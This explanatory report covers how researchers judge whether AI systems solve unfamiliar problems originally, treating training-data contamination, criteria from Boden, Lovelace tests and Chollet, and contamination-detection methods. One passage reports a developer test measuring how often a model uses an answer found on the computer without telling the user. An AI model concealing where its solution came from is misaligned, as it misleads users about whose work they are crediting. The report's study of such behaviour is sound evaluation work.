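# Testing whether an AI system can solve unfamiliar problems with originality

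## What it means to solve a problem one was not trained on

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text and then produces text. The strongest ones now write software, pass professional examinations and produce mathematical proofs. When such a system solves a problem, it may have worked out the answer, recalled it from the text it learned from, or adapted something similar in that text, and its response can be the same in every case. The difference shows on a problem that nobody has written up, because a system that only recalls has no answer to retrieve.

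Ordinary tests do little to separate these cases. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), an account of a workshop on AI measurement, compares AI testing with psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures hidden abilities. A psychometrician wants to know whether a pupil understands the mathematics or has memorised the answers, whereas a benchmark, the standard set of questions on which developers grade their models, records only whether the answer was right. The workshop's participants also disagreed about terms. When the organisers asked them to show their views on deliberately provocative statements about AI by where they stood in the room, they scattered, with almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for a machine.

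### How a model learns, and from what

Training begins with pretraining on a vast collection of text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After trillions of such steps, the model has learned grammar, facts and ways of arguing, and has memorised some passages nearly word for word. Pretraining does not favour learning a method over learning an answer, since either can improve the prediction.

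Developers then train the model on smaller and more carefully chosen material. In fine-tuning, they show it questions with good answers, or pairs of answers of which one is better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of this material consists of problems with checkable answers, so it can resemble a test far more closely than a web page does, and it can even include actual test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They found at least 49.5% of the test questions of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning set. The Olmo team had reported scores on that benchmark and has since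 corrected the error.

Training data covers all these stages, as well as whatever the developer took from its users. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that conversations with that model, the company's flagship of September 2026, were not used to train it, but that conversations with its other products, including ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, were, subject to users' settings. Anthropic (2026), on its Transparency Hub, lists user data among the sources for Claude Opus 5.5. A researcher's unpublished idea could therefore reach a model without appearing on the web, and this possibility was behind several disputes over AI discoveries in 2026. Problems could also reach a model through synthetic data. OpenAI used older models, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, to write some of Astra's training material, so a problem that one of them had learned could pass to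 Astra in paraphrase.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, attributes the secrecy to competition and the wish to avoid liability. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), by the same three researchers, explains that the EU's AI Act now obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The published summaries give little detail. OpenAI identifies the sites it crawled only by category, such as "legal and government resources", and Anthropic (2026), in its summary for Claude Opus 5, writes that its crawlers may meet "most forms of publicly available online data". The AI Accountability Lab, which grades the summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 by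 early December 2026 and could find none for 46 further models that in its view need one. It gave Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, warns that many people who rely on such laws do not appreciate their limits. The limit that matters here is that a developer could fill in every box of the form and a mathematician would still have no way to learn whether a particular lemma was in the corpus.

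It would help most if developers disclosed how much their training data overlaps with the tests. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that none discloses this adequately. Knowledge cutoffs are also imprecise. A model's training data is supposed to contain nothing after its cutoff date, but different parts of the data can end at different times. OpenAI says that its web crawling for Astra ended in about May 2026 and that the latest date for data of any kind is 6 August, four weeks before release. A problem first posted in June could therefore be missing from the crawl but still have reached the model through other data.

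### One sum at four distances

A school maths problem shows what the main terms mean. One tap fills a bath in 3 hours and another fills it in 6. How long do they take together? The trick is to count baths per hour instead of hours per bath. In one hour, the first tap fills a third of the bath and the second fills a sixth. Together they fill half the bath in an hour, so they need 2 hours to fill it.

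Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close equivalents in a model's training data. Memorisation means that the model produced an answer because that answer, or a near copy, was in the data. A model can still work out a contaminated item, just as a pupil who once saw the answer sheet may do the sum honestly. Anyone with the training data can look for contamination, but memorisation is much harder to establish because it is a claim about what caused the answer.

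Now reword the sum. One painter needs 3 hours for a fence, another needs 6, and they work side by side. A search for the original wording finds nothing, yet the answer is still 2 hours and the reasoning has not changed. This is soft contamination: the training item matches the test item in meaning but not in wording. Spiesberger and colleagues give a real case from programming. A benchmark asks for a function that flattens a list of lists into a single list, and the corpus contains a function that does exactly that, with different variable names and by a slightly different technique. (A model with internet access can also come across the answer while it is taking the test. That is search-time contamination, and no inspection of the training data will reveal it.)

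If the numbers change to 4 and 12 hours, a stored answer no longer helps, but a stored method does. A quarter plus a twelfth is a third, so the answer is 3 hours. Most people would call this a modest kind of generalisation, meaning success on problems that differ from those learned from. The new problem is in-distribution, which means it is close enough to the training data that patterns learned there carry over directly. But the line between this and contamination is not firm. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, and by that standard the old problem might well count as a duplicate of the new one. They use the term "shallow generalization" for the middle ground, where training on duplicates of some questions in a benchmark improves results on its other questions but not on related benchmarks.

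In the final version, the two taps run as before but the plug is out. Water drains at a rate proportional to its depth, reaching a quarter of a bath per hour when the bath is full. Someone who treats the drain rate as fixed will subtract that quarter from the half a bath per hour that the taps add, and answer that the bath fills in 4 hours. But the water drains more slowly while the bath is shallow, so the correct answer, which takes calculus, is about 2 hours 46 minutes. A problem is out-of-distribution if it differs from the training data in a stated respect, which here is the method it needs. This problem is out-of-distribution for a pupil who has only been taught fixed rates, but it is a standard exercise for a model trained on many university textbooks.

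How unfamiliar a problem is depends on what the solver has already seen, and is a matter of degree. Classical statistics drew a sharper line: a learner generalised if it did well on new samples from the same source as the old ones. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 argues that this definition no longer suits language models, which easily handle novel phrasings and misspelt questions. The essay instead treats generalisation as a continuous spectrum of how far a system can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. It also points out that a developer who knows only what kind of question to expect can produce training data aimed at it, which weakens the test without contaminating it in the strict sense. For example, training on ten thousand newly written arithmetic problems about baths would make a test of such problems largely familiar, even if none of the test items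 were among them.

Anyone who claims that a problem is unfamiliar to a model needs to specify how it differs and from what. Suppose a model was trained on problems about two taps filling a tank. A problem with fifty taps requires a longer calculation, while one that charges for water by the litre, with prices in two currencies, combines the original problem with a second skill. The model may manage one of these changes and fail at the other, so it is not very informative to say only that it "generalises out of distribution". If the training data is secret, the tester also has to guess what the model was trained on, usually from what is common on the web.

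### New to whom?

This report calls problems unfamiliar and solutions original. A solution is original if it is both new and valuable. Newness alone is easy to achieve. For example, a problem that asks how long two taps take to fill a bath together, if they take 7.31 and 11.87 hours separately, may never have appeared before, but nobody would admire someone for solving it.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) adds surprise to the definition and separates two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is H-creative (historically creative) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. Her example of P-creativity is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting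 up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's achievement is no smaller because Shakespeare had the idea first. Boden writes that historians and users of encyclopaedias care about H-creativity, but P-creativity is what matters for understanding how a mind arrives at ideas.

For a language model, "new to its maker" can mean new to the system or new to its training data. A theorem may have appeared in one document among billions and left no usable trace in the model. If the model then proves the theorem, it has done something like what the girl did, though an inspector who finds the document will suspect recall. A result can also be new in history even though every step is routine for anyone who knows the literature. Boden's account allows for such differences of degree, because she prefers to ask how creative an idea is, and in which ways, rather than whether it is creative. She describes unfamiliar combinations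 of familiar ideas, exploration within an established style of thinking, and, most radically, changes to the style itself that make previously impossible thoughts possible.

The room for originality depends on the task. Boden observes that players of noughts and crosses have made every possible move countless times, whereas the possible moves in chess, though finite, are astronomically many, and nobody will ever exhaust the possible sonnets. An open-ended setting has no fixed list of permitted moves or no single correct answer, and sometimes no stated goal. Chess is not open-ended despite its size, because it has a fixed list of permitted moves and an agreed way to win. "How long do the taps take?" is a closed question, while "invent a sum that would teach a class about rates" is an open-ended one. The second has no answer key that could leak into the training data, which removes one worry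 about recall, but someone has to judge whether the result is good.

### Five claims in one

The statement that an AI system solved a new problem combines five claims, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another. The rest of this report sorts the evidence by claim, but this division is not a standard from the research literature.

1. The solution is correct.
2. The problem and its answer were not in the training data.
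3. The decisive idea was not there either.
4. No person or document supplied it during the work.
5. The system can repeat the success.

A benchmark score by itself measures only correctness. To show that a problem and its answer were absent from the training data, researchers can search the data if it is open, or use problems that were kept secret or written after the training cutoff. Finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one, because the researchers may have searched for the wrong words.

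The claim that the decisive idea was absent from the training data is much stronger. In the bath sum, that idea is to switch to baths per hour. A model could have learned it from a page about electrical circuits, since the same arithmetic shows that resistors of 3 and 6 ohms in parallel give 2 ohms. A search for baths or taps would not find that page. Boden lists analogies among creative combinations, so she would be more willing than a strict examiner to call it original to carry the idea from circuits to plumbing. Formal criteria for problem-solving are meant to make such judgements less a matter of taste, but someone still has to decide which step of a solution was the decisive one.

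Help during the work can undermine a claim of originality even when the training data did not contain the solution. Boden makes the same reservation about the girl and *Macbeth*, saying that the case changes if an adult had been steering the conversation and had supplied one or more of the key ideas. An AI system may get such help from a researcher who suggests an approach, or from a document it opens through its harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. Anthropic tests for a version of this by giving Claude programming tasks on a computer where the answer is already available, for instance in a newer release of the software that contains the fix. It measures how often the model uses that answer without telling the user. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5. A user who isn't told doesn't know where some of the solution's ideas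 came from, and will credit the system with somebody else's work.

Repetition matters because a language model chooses its words partly by chance, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Spiesberger and colleagues drew eight answers to each question when they estimated accuracy. Repeating a test is harder with a famous open problem, because once someone publishes the solution, it can enter the training data of every later model. A fair repetition then needs the original model or a different problem of similar difficulty. A proof that a system found once in a thousand attempts is still a proof, but it leaves uncertain how the same system would do on the next problem.

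## Proposed criteria for general problem-solving and originality

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define in advance what a machine would have to do to deserve credit for intelligence or originality. We can compare their criteria by applying each to the same three imaginary systems. A giant lookup table stores an answer to every question its builders thought of. A random generator prints letters by chance and, given long enough, will print anything. A recombiner builds its answers from pieces of the texts in a large library. A sensible criterion should reject the table and the generator. People disagree about the recombiner, and the disagreement matters because critics often describe language models this way.

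### The Lovelace tests

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, "has no pretensions to originate anything". Alan Turing recast her objection in 1950 as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, which he thought was false. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, wanted a stricter standard than surprise. They proposed that an artificial agent passes the Lovelace test if it meets three conditions:

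1. The agent produces an output.
2. The output results from processes that the agent can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. The agent's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced it.

In *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, a paper for a 2001 conference on computer games, Bringsjord says that an explanation must appeal to the system's architecture, store of knowledge and core functions. The designer may freeze and inspect all of these, and may take a year or two. Bringsjord imagines that OTTER, a theorem-proving program, settles a question that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and that the press calls it brilliant. OTTER would still fail, because its designer could point to the axioms, the search procedure and the rules of inference. Bringsjord and Ferrucci's own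 story-writing program, BRUTUS, also fails. It can write that a character's eyes were "like big bleeding suns", but only because Ferrucci had supplied a list of bizarre modifiers and a grammar for attaching them to nouns.

The lookup table fails this test because its designer can point to the row that holds the answer. Bringsjord told Mind Matters (2020) that a machine-written novel of the right sort would get his attention, but that he would first have to rule out stored passages planted by someone who was counting on him not to know Proust. The random generator also fails, because even if it prints a fine sonnet, its designer can explain that it draws letters by chance. It also cannot repeat the feat, and Bringsjord expects a system that passes to be able to produce other work as impressive.

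Whether the recombiner passes depends on how detailed the designer's explanation must be. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that nothing can pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build a system could, with enough time, explain its output. For a system that learns, the designer could work out what data it needed. If that explanation is enough, every language model fails. But if the designer must trace a particular sentence through billions of learned numbers, almost every sentence passes, however dull.

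Whether an output can be explained does not determine whether it is original. Nobody can say exactly why a language model chose one polite greeting over another, but that doesn't make the greeting original. Nor would a complete account of Shakespeare's brain make *Macbeth* unoriginal. An output could also pass the test today and fail it in ten years because engineers had built better tools for inspecting models. Bringsjord and his co-authors made a similar point against Turing. According to a passage from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprinted by Mind Matters (2020), they held that computers do unintended things because their builders are not clever or careful enough, and that this is no reason to say the computer originated anything. The same objection can be made to their own third condition, since a designer who cannot explain an output may not be clever enough.

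Riedl's test leaves out the designer. A human judge chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and a set of constraints. His example is a love story in which aliens carry off the boy and the girl he loves has to rescue the world, with a talking cat as her helper. The system passes if the judge is satisfied that the result is the chosen type of work and meets every constraint. The judge doesn't assess its beauty, and it needn't be better than what an average unskilled person could make. A referee who is an expert on that type of work can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person.

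Each judge sets one constraint, then two, then three, and stops at the first failure. The agent's creativity score is the average result across all judges. Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but his formula averages the number of the first test failed, which is one higher. If three judges see their first failures at the fourth, sixth and eighth tests, the formula gives 6, although the system passed 5 on average. This error does not affect comparisons between systems. A more serious limitation, which Riedl acknowledges, is that he knows no way yet to measure how hard a given set of constraints is, so five constraints from one judge may be easier to meet than three from another. *Creativity and Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, also notes that the test takes a lot of human labour.

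Constraints rule out any lookup table that someone could build, because a judge who picks ten story elements from a list of a thousand has more than 10²³ combinations to choose from. An imaginary table with a row for every combination would still pass, because the judge sees only the result. Constraints also rule out the random generator, since each one makes success by chance less likely. The recombiner, however, does well. Riedl wrote in 2014 that no existing story generator could pass, but a current language model will write the story of the talking cat in seconds. This shows that the model can follow unusual instructions and that it probably did not retrieve the whole story. It could still have taken the plot from one book and the jokes from another, so passing the test reveals little about where the decisive idea came from.

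Stavrovsky (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Creativity*, objects that both tests are behaviourist, meaning they measure only outward behaviour, and so cannot prove that a machine thinks. This objection applies better to Riedl's test than to the original, in which the designer looks inside the machine.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Riedl's score measures how well a system performs, but not how much built-in knowledge or training it needed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that developers can give a system skill at any task they know of in advance by building in knowledge or adding training data. His example is a lookup table that handles a situation it does not contain by using the entry for the most similar one. With unlimited examples, such a table could play any video game well but would be useless at almost anything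 else. He also cites OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, meaning how much new skill a learner gains at tasks that require it to adapt, given a certain amount of prior knowledge and experience. He makes this exact using algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a string, H(s), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million sevens in a row, but almost certainly none can print a particular string of a million random digits. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when given r as input, so it is small if r already contains most of the information needed to produce s.

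Let S be the shortest program that performs a task at the required level. Three quantities describe how a system reached that level:

- Priors, P, are the share of S that the system contained before it began to train on the task: P = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S).
- Experience, E, is the relevant information that training offered and the system did not yet have. At each step, one takes H(S | current system) − H(S | current system and new data), then adds up the results and divides by H(S). Irrelevant data, and data that the system has already absorbed, count for nothing.
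- Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of S that is still missing when one has the initial system and B, the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training: GD = H(S | B, initial system) / H(S). (Chollet's prose describes this as the share "explained", but the formula gives the share left unexplained.)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest behaviour that worked in training fails in the test. Chollet gives the example of points on a line, where −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have labelled it correctly.

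For a set of tasks, the intelligence of a system is then

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

where θ is the required level of skill and ω the value that the tester places on reaching it. The sum runs over every course of training C that brings the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p(C).

Suppose two systems learn a board game, and the shortest program that plays it well enough is 1,000 bits long. Each system starts with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. Both study the same collection of games, which contains the other 800 bits. The simplest program that fits the collection, together with what the systems knew at the start, leaves 500 of the 1,000 bits unexplained, so GD is 0.5. The fast system absorbs all 800 missing bits in one pass, so E is 0.8. With ω and θ set to 1 and success certain, it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The slow system absorbs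 200 bits in each of four passes. If each pass counts as one step, the collection contains 800 bits that the system lacks at the first step, then 600, 400 and 200. These add up to 2,000 bits, so E is 2.0 and the score is 0.5 / (0.2 + 2.0), or about 0.23. The two systems now play equally well and would get the same benchmark score, but the fast one has more than twice the intelligence by Chollet's measure.

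A lookup table with the answers built in scores zero, because nothing about S is left to find, so GD is zero. A table filled by training scores little better, because it needs examples of nearly every situation it will meet. Once training covers those, the simplest program that fits the training also succeeds in the test, so GD is again close to zero. The random generator finds a good program so rarely that p(C) is tiny. The recombiner gets partial credit. If everything it read before meeting the task counts as priors, P is large, but it still scores above zero when the task requires something that its reading and the training examples do not directly supply. Partial credit seems to suit the recombiner better than a pass or fail verdict.

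Chollet also distinguishes what is new to the system from what is new to its developer. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the puzzle may be new to the program, but only the engineer has shown intelligence. His formula takes the initial system into account, so it does not credit the program for the engineer's solution. In 2019 he thought the neural networks of the time resembled his improved lookup table, though he left open that later ones might generalise more strongly.

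In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that intelligence, a "sprawling intuitive notion", reduces to efficiency, but grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use, and does not claim to have found the one true definition.

However, nobody can compute his quantities for a real model. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but P and E depend on differences between complexities, and two upper limits don't determine the difference between them. For a language model, even the inputs to the calculation are missing. Nobody can write down the shortest program that reviews contracts well, and outsiders don't have the training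 data needed to estimate what the model knew at the start. Chollet speaks only of a "computable approximation", and his practical substitute was ARC, a set of puzzles that assume little prior knowledge.

### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Chollet's formula applies to learning specified tasks. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider systems that keep producing new things, which they call artefacts: these may be scientific papers, designs or ways of playing a game. An observer studies the artefacts in order and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artefact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

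- Novelty: ∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T such that L(t, T′) > L(t, T). However much the observer has seen, and whichever later artefact one picks, a still later one is harder to predict.
- Learnability: ∀T, ∀t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T). The more of the earlier artefacts the observer has seen, the easier it is to predict a given later one.

Their everyday example is a student who follows another laboratory's papers. If the student stopped reading today, later papers would become more and more surprising, but reading each paper helps with the next. Both conditions are needed, because a series of ever stranger, unrelated papers would surprise the student without teaching anything.

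Random noise fails for a similar reason, even if someone keeps changing how it is generated. If a machine rolls a fair die forever, an observer soon learns to give each face a one in six chance. After that, the millionth roll is no harder to predict than the thousandth, so the machine is no longer novel. Hughes and colleagues make the same argument about a television that shows static, then add a remote control that keeps switching it to an arbitrary new kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so the system is not learnable.

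A lookup table has finitely many entries, so an observer who has learned them all finds nothing new in it. But open-endedness is defined relative to the observer, and a human can take a long time to learn every entry. Hughes and colleagues concede that a person who read ever harder articles from a fixed copy of Wikipedia might find the series open-ended until their memory was full. A table of other people's discoveries can therefore seem open-ended for years. To recognize the discoveries as old, the observer must already know what is in the table, which for an AI system means knowing the system's training data.

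They reason the same way about recombination, arguing that a model trained on a fixed collection of data is not open-ended for any observer who can model that collection, since such an observer eventually has nothing left to learn from the model. They allow two exceptions. First, developers retrain models on new data, so the collection isn't really fixed. Second, a model might be able to recombine ideas without end by using text it receives while it works, provided that something outside the model checks which combinations are valid. The second exception covers much current practice, such as having a model propose proofs and a separate program check them.

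The definition is also of little use for judging a single solution. A mathematician who proves one astonishing theorem and then retires is not open-ended, while a novelist who keeps adding to an imaginary history indefinitely might be. The definition accounts for truth and usefulness only through the observer's choice of what to predict. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of Go, as open-ended for expert players, because it kept finding strategies that surprised them and they improved by studying its play. It would never have been novel to an oracle that already knew perfect play, and an average player would at some point have found it too strange to learn from. The result therefore depends on the observer, which is acceptable as long as the tester states who is observing.

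### Boden's three types, and whether recombination counts

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, classifies creative ideas by how they come about, as well as by whom they are new to. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within an established style, or "conceptual space", whose rules may be largely unspoken. A composer who writes a new fugue, for example, finds a possibility that the rules for fugues already allowed. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules. Chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring, which made a whole branch of chemistry thinkable. OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark, alters problems in ways based on these three types.

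By Boden's account, the lookup table creates nothing, since it already holds every idea it will output. The random generator produces many new ideas, but almost none of them are valuable. Boden remarks that a computer can combine stored concepts "until kingdom come", and that the hard part is generating and pruning the combinations so that many of them are worth having. So if a person does the pruning, for example by reading ten thousand outputs and publishing the one good one, much of the creativity belongs to that person.

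A system that recombines familiar ideas qualifies if it can reject the poor combinations itself. In 2009 Boden thought that combination was the hardest of the three types of creativity for computers, because recognizing apt combinations requires a huge store of cultural knowledge. Her example of what programs could do then was JAPE, which produced riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Language models have since acquired a far larger store of associations, which weakens her reason for pessimism, but a system can know many associations and still choose poorly among them.

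Boden considers recombination original and points out that Shakespeare's imagery relies on it. She adds that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring conceptual spaces rather than transforming them. A critic could reply that a system which only rearranges its training text can never leave the conceptual space of the people who wrote it. Boden partly supports this view in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), where she writes that the deepest creativity involves thinking something one could not have thought before, given the conceptual spaces in one's mind. Demis Hassabis proposes applying this standard to physics by testing whether a system that knows only earlier physics could arrive at relativity.

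But the types are hard to tell apart. Boden reports an objection by Wiggins that transformation is just exploration at a higher level, a search through possible sets of rules. She answers that exploration leaves the starting rules unchanged, while transformation alters some of them. She also admits that any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge which changes are fundamental. Even Kekulé's ring could be classed as a combination, since chemists knew about carbon chains and everybody knew about closed loops.

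Much of the dispute therefore depends on how large the recombined pieces are. Every English sonnet recombines letters, and every formal proof recombines axioms and rules of inference, but this doesn't make all sonnets and proofs unoriginal. The criticism that a system only recombines existing material is stronger when the pieces are whole paragraphs or whole lemmas. It becomes informative when the critic identifies the pieces and shows where they had already appeared together.

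### What a tester would have to know

The original Lovelace test requires the designer's knowledge of the system and an agreed standard for explanations. A model's developer has that knowledge, but outsiders usually don't. Nobody has supplied a standard, and without one the same output can pass or fail. Riedl's version requires only judges, a referee and access to the system, so anyone willing to spend the time can run it. It is the easiest of these criteria to apply, largely because judges don't have to determine where the ideas came from.

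Testers can't calculate Chollet's exact quantities, but they can control for what those quantities represent. They can give people and machines the same unfamiliar tasks, keep those tasks from the developers, and count how many examples or attempts each person or machine needs. The comparison is fair only if the people and machines start with similar relevant knowledge, which is the hardest thing to establish when the machine is a language model.

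To apply Hughes and colleagues' definition, a tester has to choose an observer and a measure of error in advance, without reference to the system under test. They suggest asking people how novel and learnable the artefacts are, using language models as judges, or training a program to predict the next artefact. All of these are feasible, but no tester can obtain the endless series in the definition, since after any finite number of artefacts the next might be the first dull one or the first surprising one. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define open-endedness up to a time limit. They put the limit at about a month of training for AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated world, because its novelty then began to level off.

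Applying Boden's types requires describing the style the system was working in. This is easy for chess and hard for music, where, as Boden notes, scholars spend lifetimes trying to state a style's rules. A tester who wants to call an idea new in history must also search what other people have written, and a later find can always overturn the verdict. Whether an idea was new to the system depends on its training data, which outsiders can search only for the few models whose data is public.

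## Searching the training data for the test and its answers

The most direct way to learn whether a model could have recalled an answer is to search its training data for the question. Few outsiders have that data, so researchers have also developed methods that use only the probabilities a model assigns to text, or only the answers it gives. The evidence becomes more indirect as access shrinks. Researchers who have only the answers must infer that the question was in the training data, because they can't look for the page where it appears.

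### Matching text in the training data

Developers usually check for contamination by matching word sequences. A program searches the training data for each run of, say, 13 consecutive words from a test question. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, report that OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. The method is simple and fast, but it misses lightly reworded questions. One problem in GSM-8K, a benchmark of school maths, begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". Yang and colleagues' reworded version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" and continues in the same way. The two versions share no run longer than four words, but the same solution works for both.

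They then trained models on reworded test questions to see how far the scores would rise. A version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) went from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, a related model rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above GPT-4's 67.0%. Even training on a Chinese translation of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, raised the Llama model's score from 54.8% to 80.9%. These are worst cases, because the models trained on rewordings of the test itself, and for MMLU they went through the reworded questions 16 times.

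Word matching also flags test questions that aren't in the training data. Yang and colleagues show two algebra problems that share only their answer options ("True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True"). A program that counts the options as part of the question reports a match.

Searching by meaning avoids some of these errors. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But two different questions about American history also get similar lists, so testers will flag many unrelated questions if they accept loose matches and miss rewordings if they demand close ones. Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to draw up a shortlist, then had a strong language model judge whether each pair posed the same problem. In two widely used pretraining collections, they found versions of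 8% to 18% of the problems in HumanEval. They also found versions of 12.8% of the HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of synthetic training data written by GPT-3.5.

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the same two stages to the open training data of Olmo 3. They searched all of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, but only a 1% sample of the pretraining text. Even so, they found a duplicate in meaning for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of their problems from CodeForces, a site that runs programming contests. They then tested the filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team have described, and several standard ones. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all of them together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. The true number of duplicates is probably higher, because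 the judging model missed 30% of one kind of CodeForces duplicate that the researchers had identified by hand.

To measure how much duplicates help a model, which a count can't show, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 10,000 examples, including 500 newly written duplicates of questions from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Half of MuSR's questions had four duplicates each, and the other half had none. The researchers had estimated the rate of four per question from MBPP's duplicates in the Olmo data. On the half without duplicates, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models fine-tuned on clean data. A common remedy for contamination is to delete the affected questions and report the score on the rest. If training on some questions also raises the score on the others, the corrected score is still too high.

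The size of the effect is uncertain, so even a tester who has found every duplicate cannot say how many points to subtract. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse during fine-tuning, from 57.4% to 51.0%. In separate experiments, training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised the score, and one version lowered it. Training on duplicates of MBPP questions also raised the score on a different test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. This gain looks more like learning to program than learning a test.

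Looser searches also make it harder to say what counts as a match. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that tolerates changed words, and lists 36 benchmark questions that the researchers flagged only through this kind of search, each with a manual verdict. For a question about electric circuits, the tool found a sentence explaining that charges flow in one direction in direct current. The verdict was "semantic contamination". But a question about electricity is meant to test whether the model has learned such facts, which it could only have learned from sentences like that one. The same kind of match would be much more damaging for a puzzle that is supposed to require fresh reasoning.

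A search can also miss text that is in the training data if the capitalization or punctuation differs. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) searched two huge collections of web text for long passages of published books that language models had reproduced from memory. An exact search failed to find about 90% of the passages longer than 150 words, but a search that ignored capital letters and punctuation failed to find only about 13%.

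### Using the model's probabilities

Some tests don't require access to the training data, only to the probabilities a model assigns to text. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, noticed that benchmark creators usually publish their questions as a file in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, there is no reason for a model to assign it a higher probability than other orders unless the model trained on the file. Training on the file may teach the model which question follows which, and it will then assign the published order a higher probability.

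To run the test, the researcher joins all the questions into one long text and records the log probability the model gives it, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens. The researcher then shuffles the questions and records the log probability again, many times over. The result is a p-value:

p = (number of shuffles that score higher than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

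Suppose there are 99 shuffles and the published order scores higher than all of them. Then p = (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01. If the model had never seen the file, the published order would be one of 100 arbitrary orders and would score highest by chance once in 100 tests. If four shuffles had scored higher, p would be 5/100, or 0.05. Someone who tests 100 uncontaminated benchmarks should expect about one p-value as low as 0.01, so that result does not mean the model has a 99% chance of being contaminated.

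With 99 shuffles, p can never fall below 0.01, and stronger evidence would take an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues also cut the file into about 50 pieces, compare the published order within each piece with the average of its shuffles, and use a standard statistical test (a t-test) to check whether the published order does better on average across the pieces. To measure the test's sensitivity, they trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on text that included benchmark files, each inserted a known number of times. For one file with ten copies, p was about 2 in 100 billion. The test could not reliably detect files with a single copy, but became reliable at about four copies.

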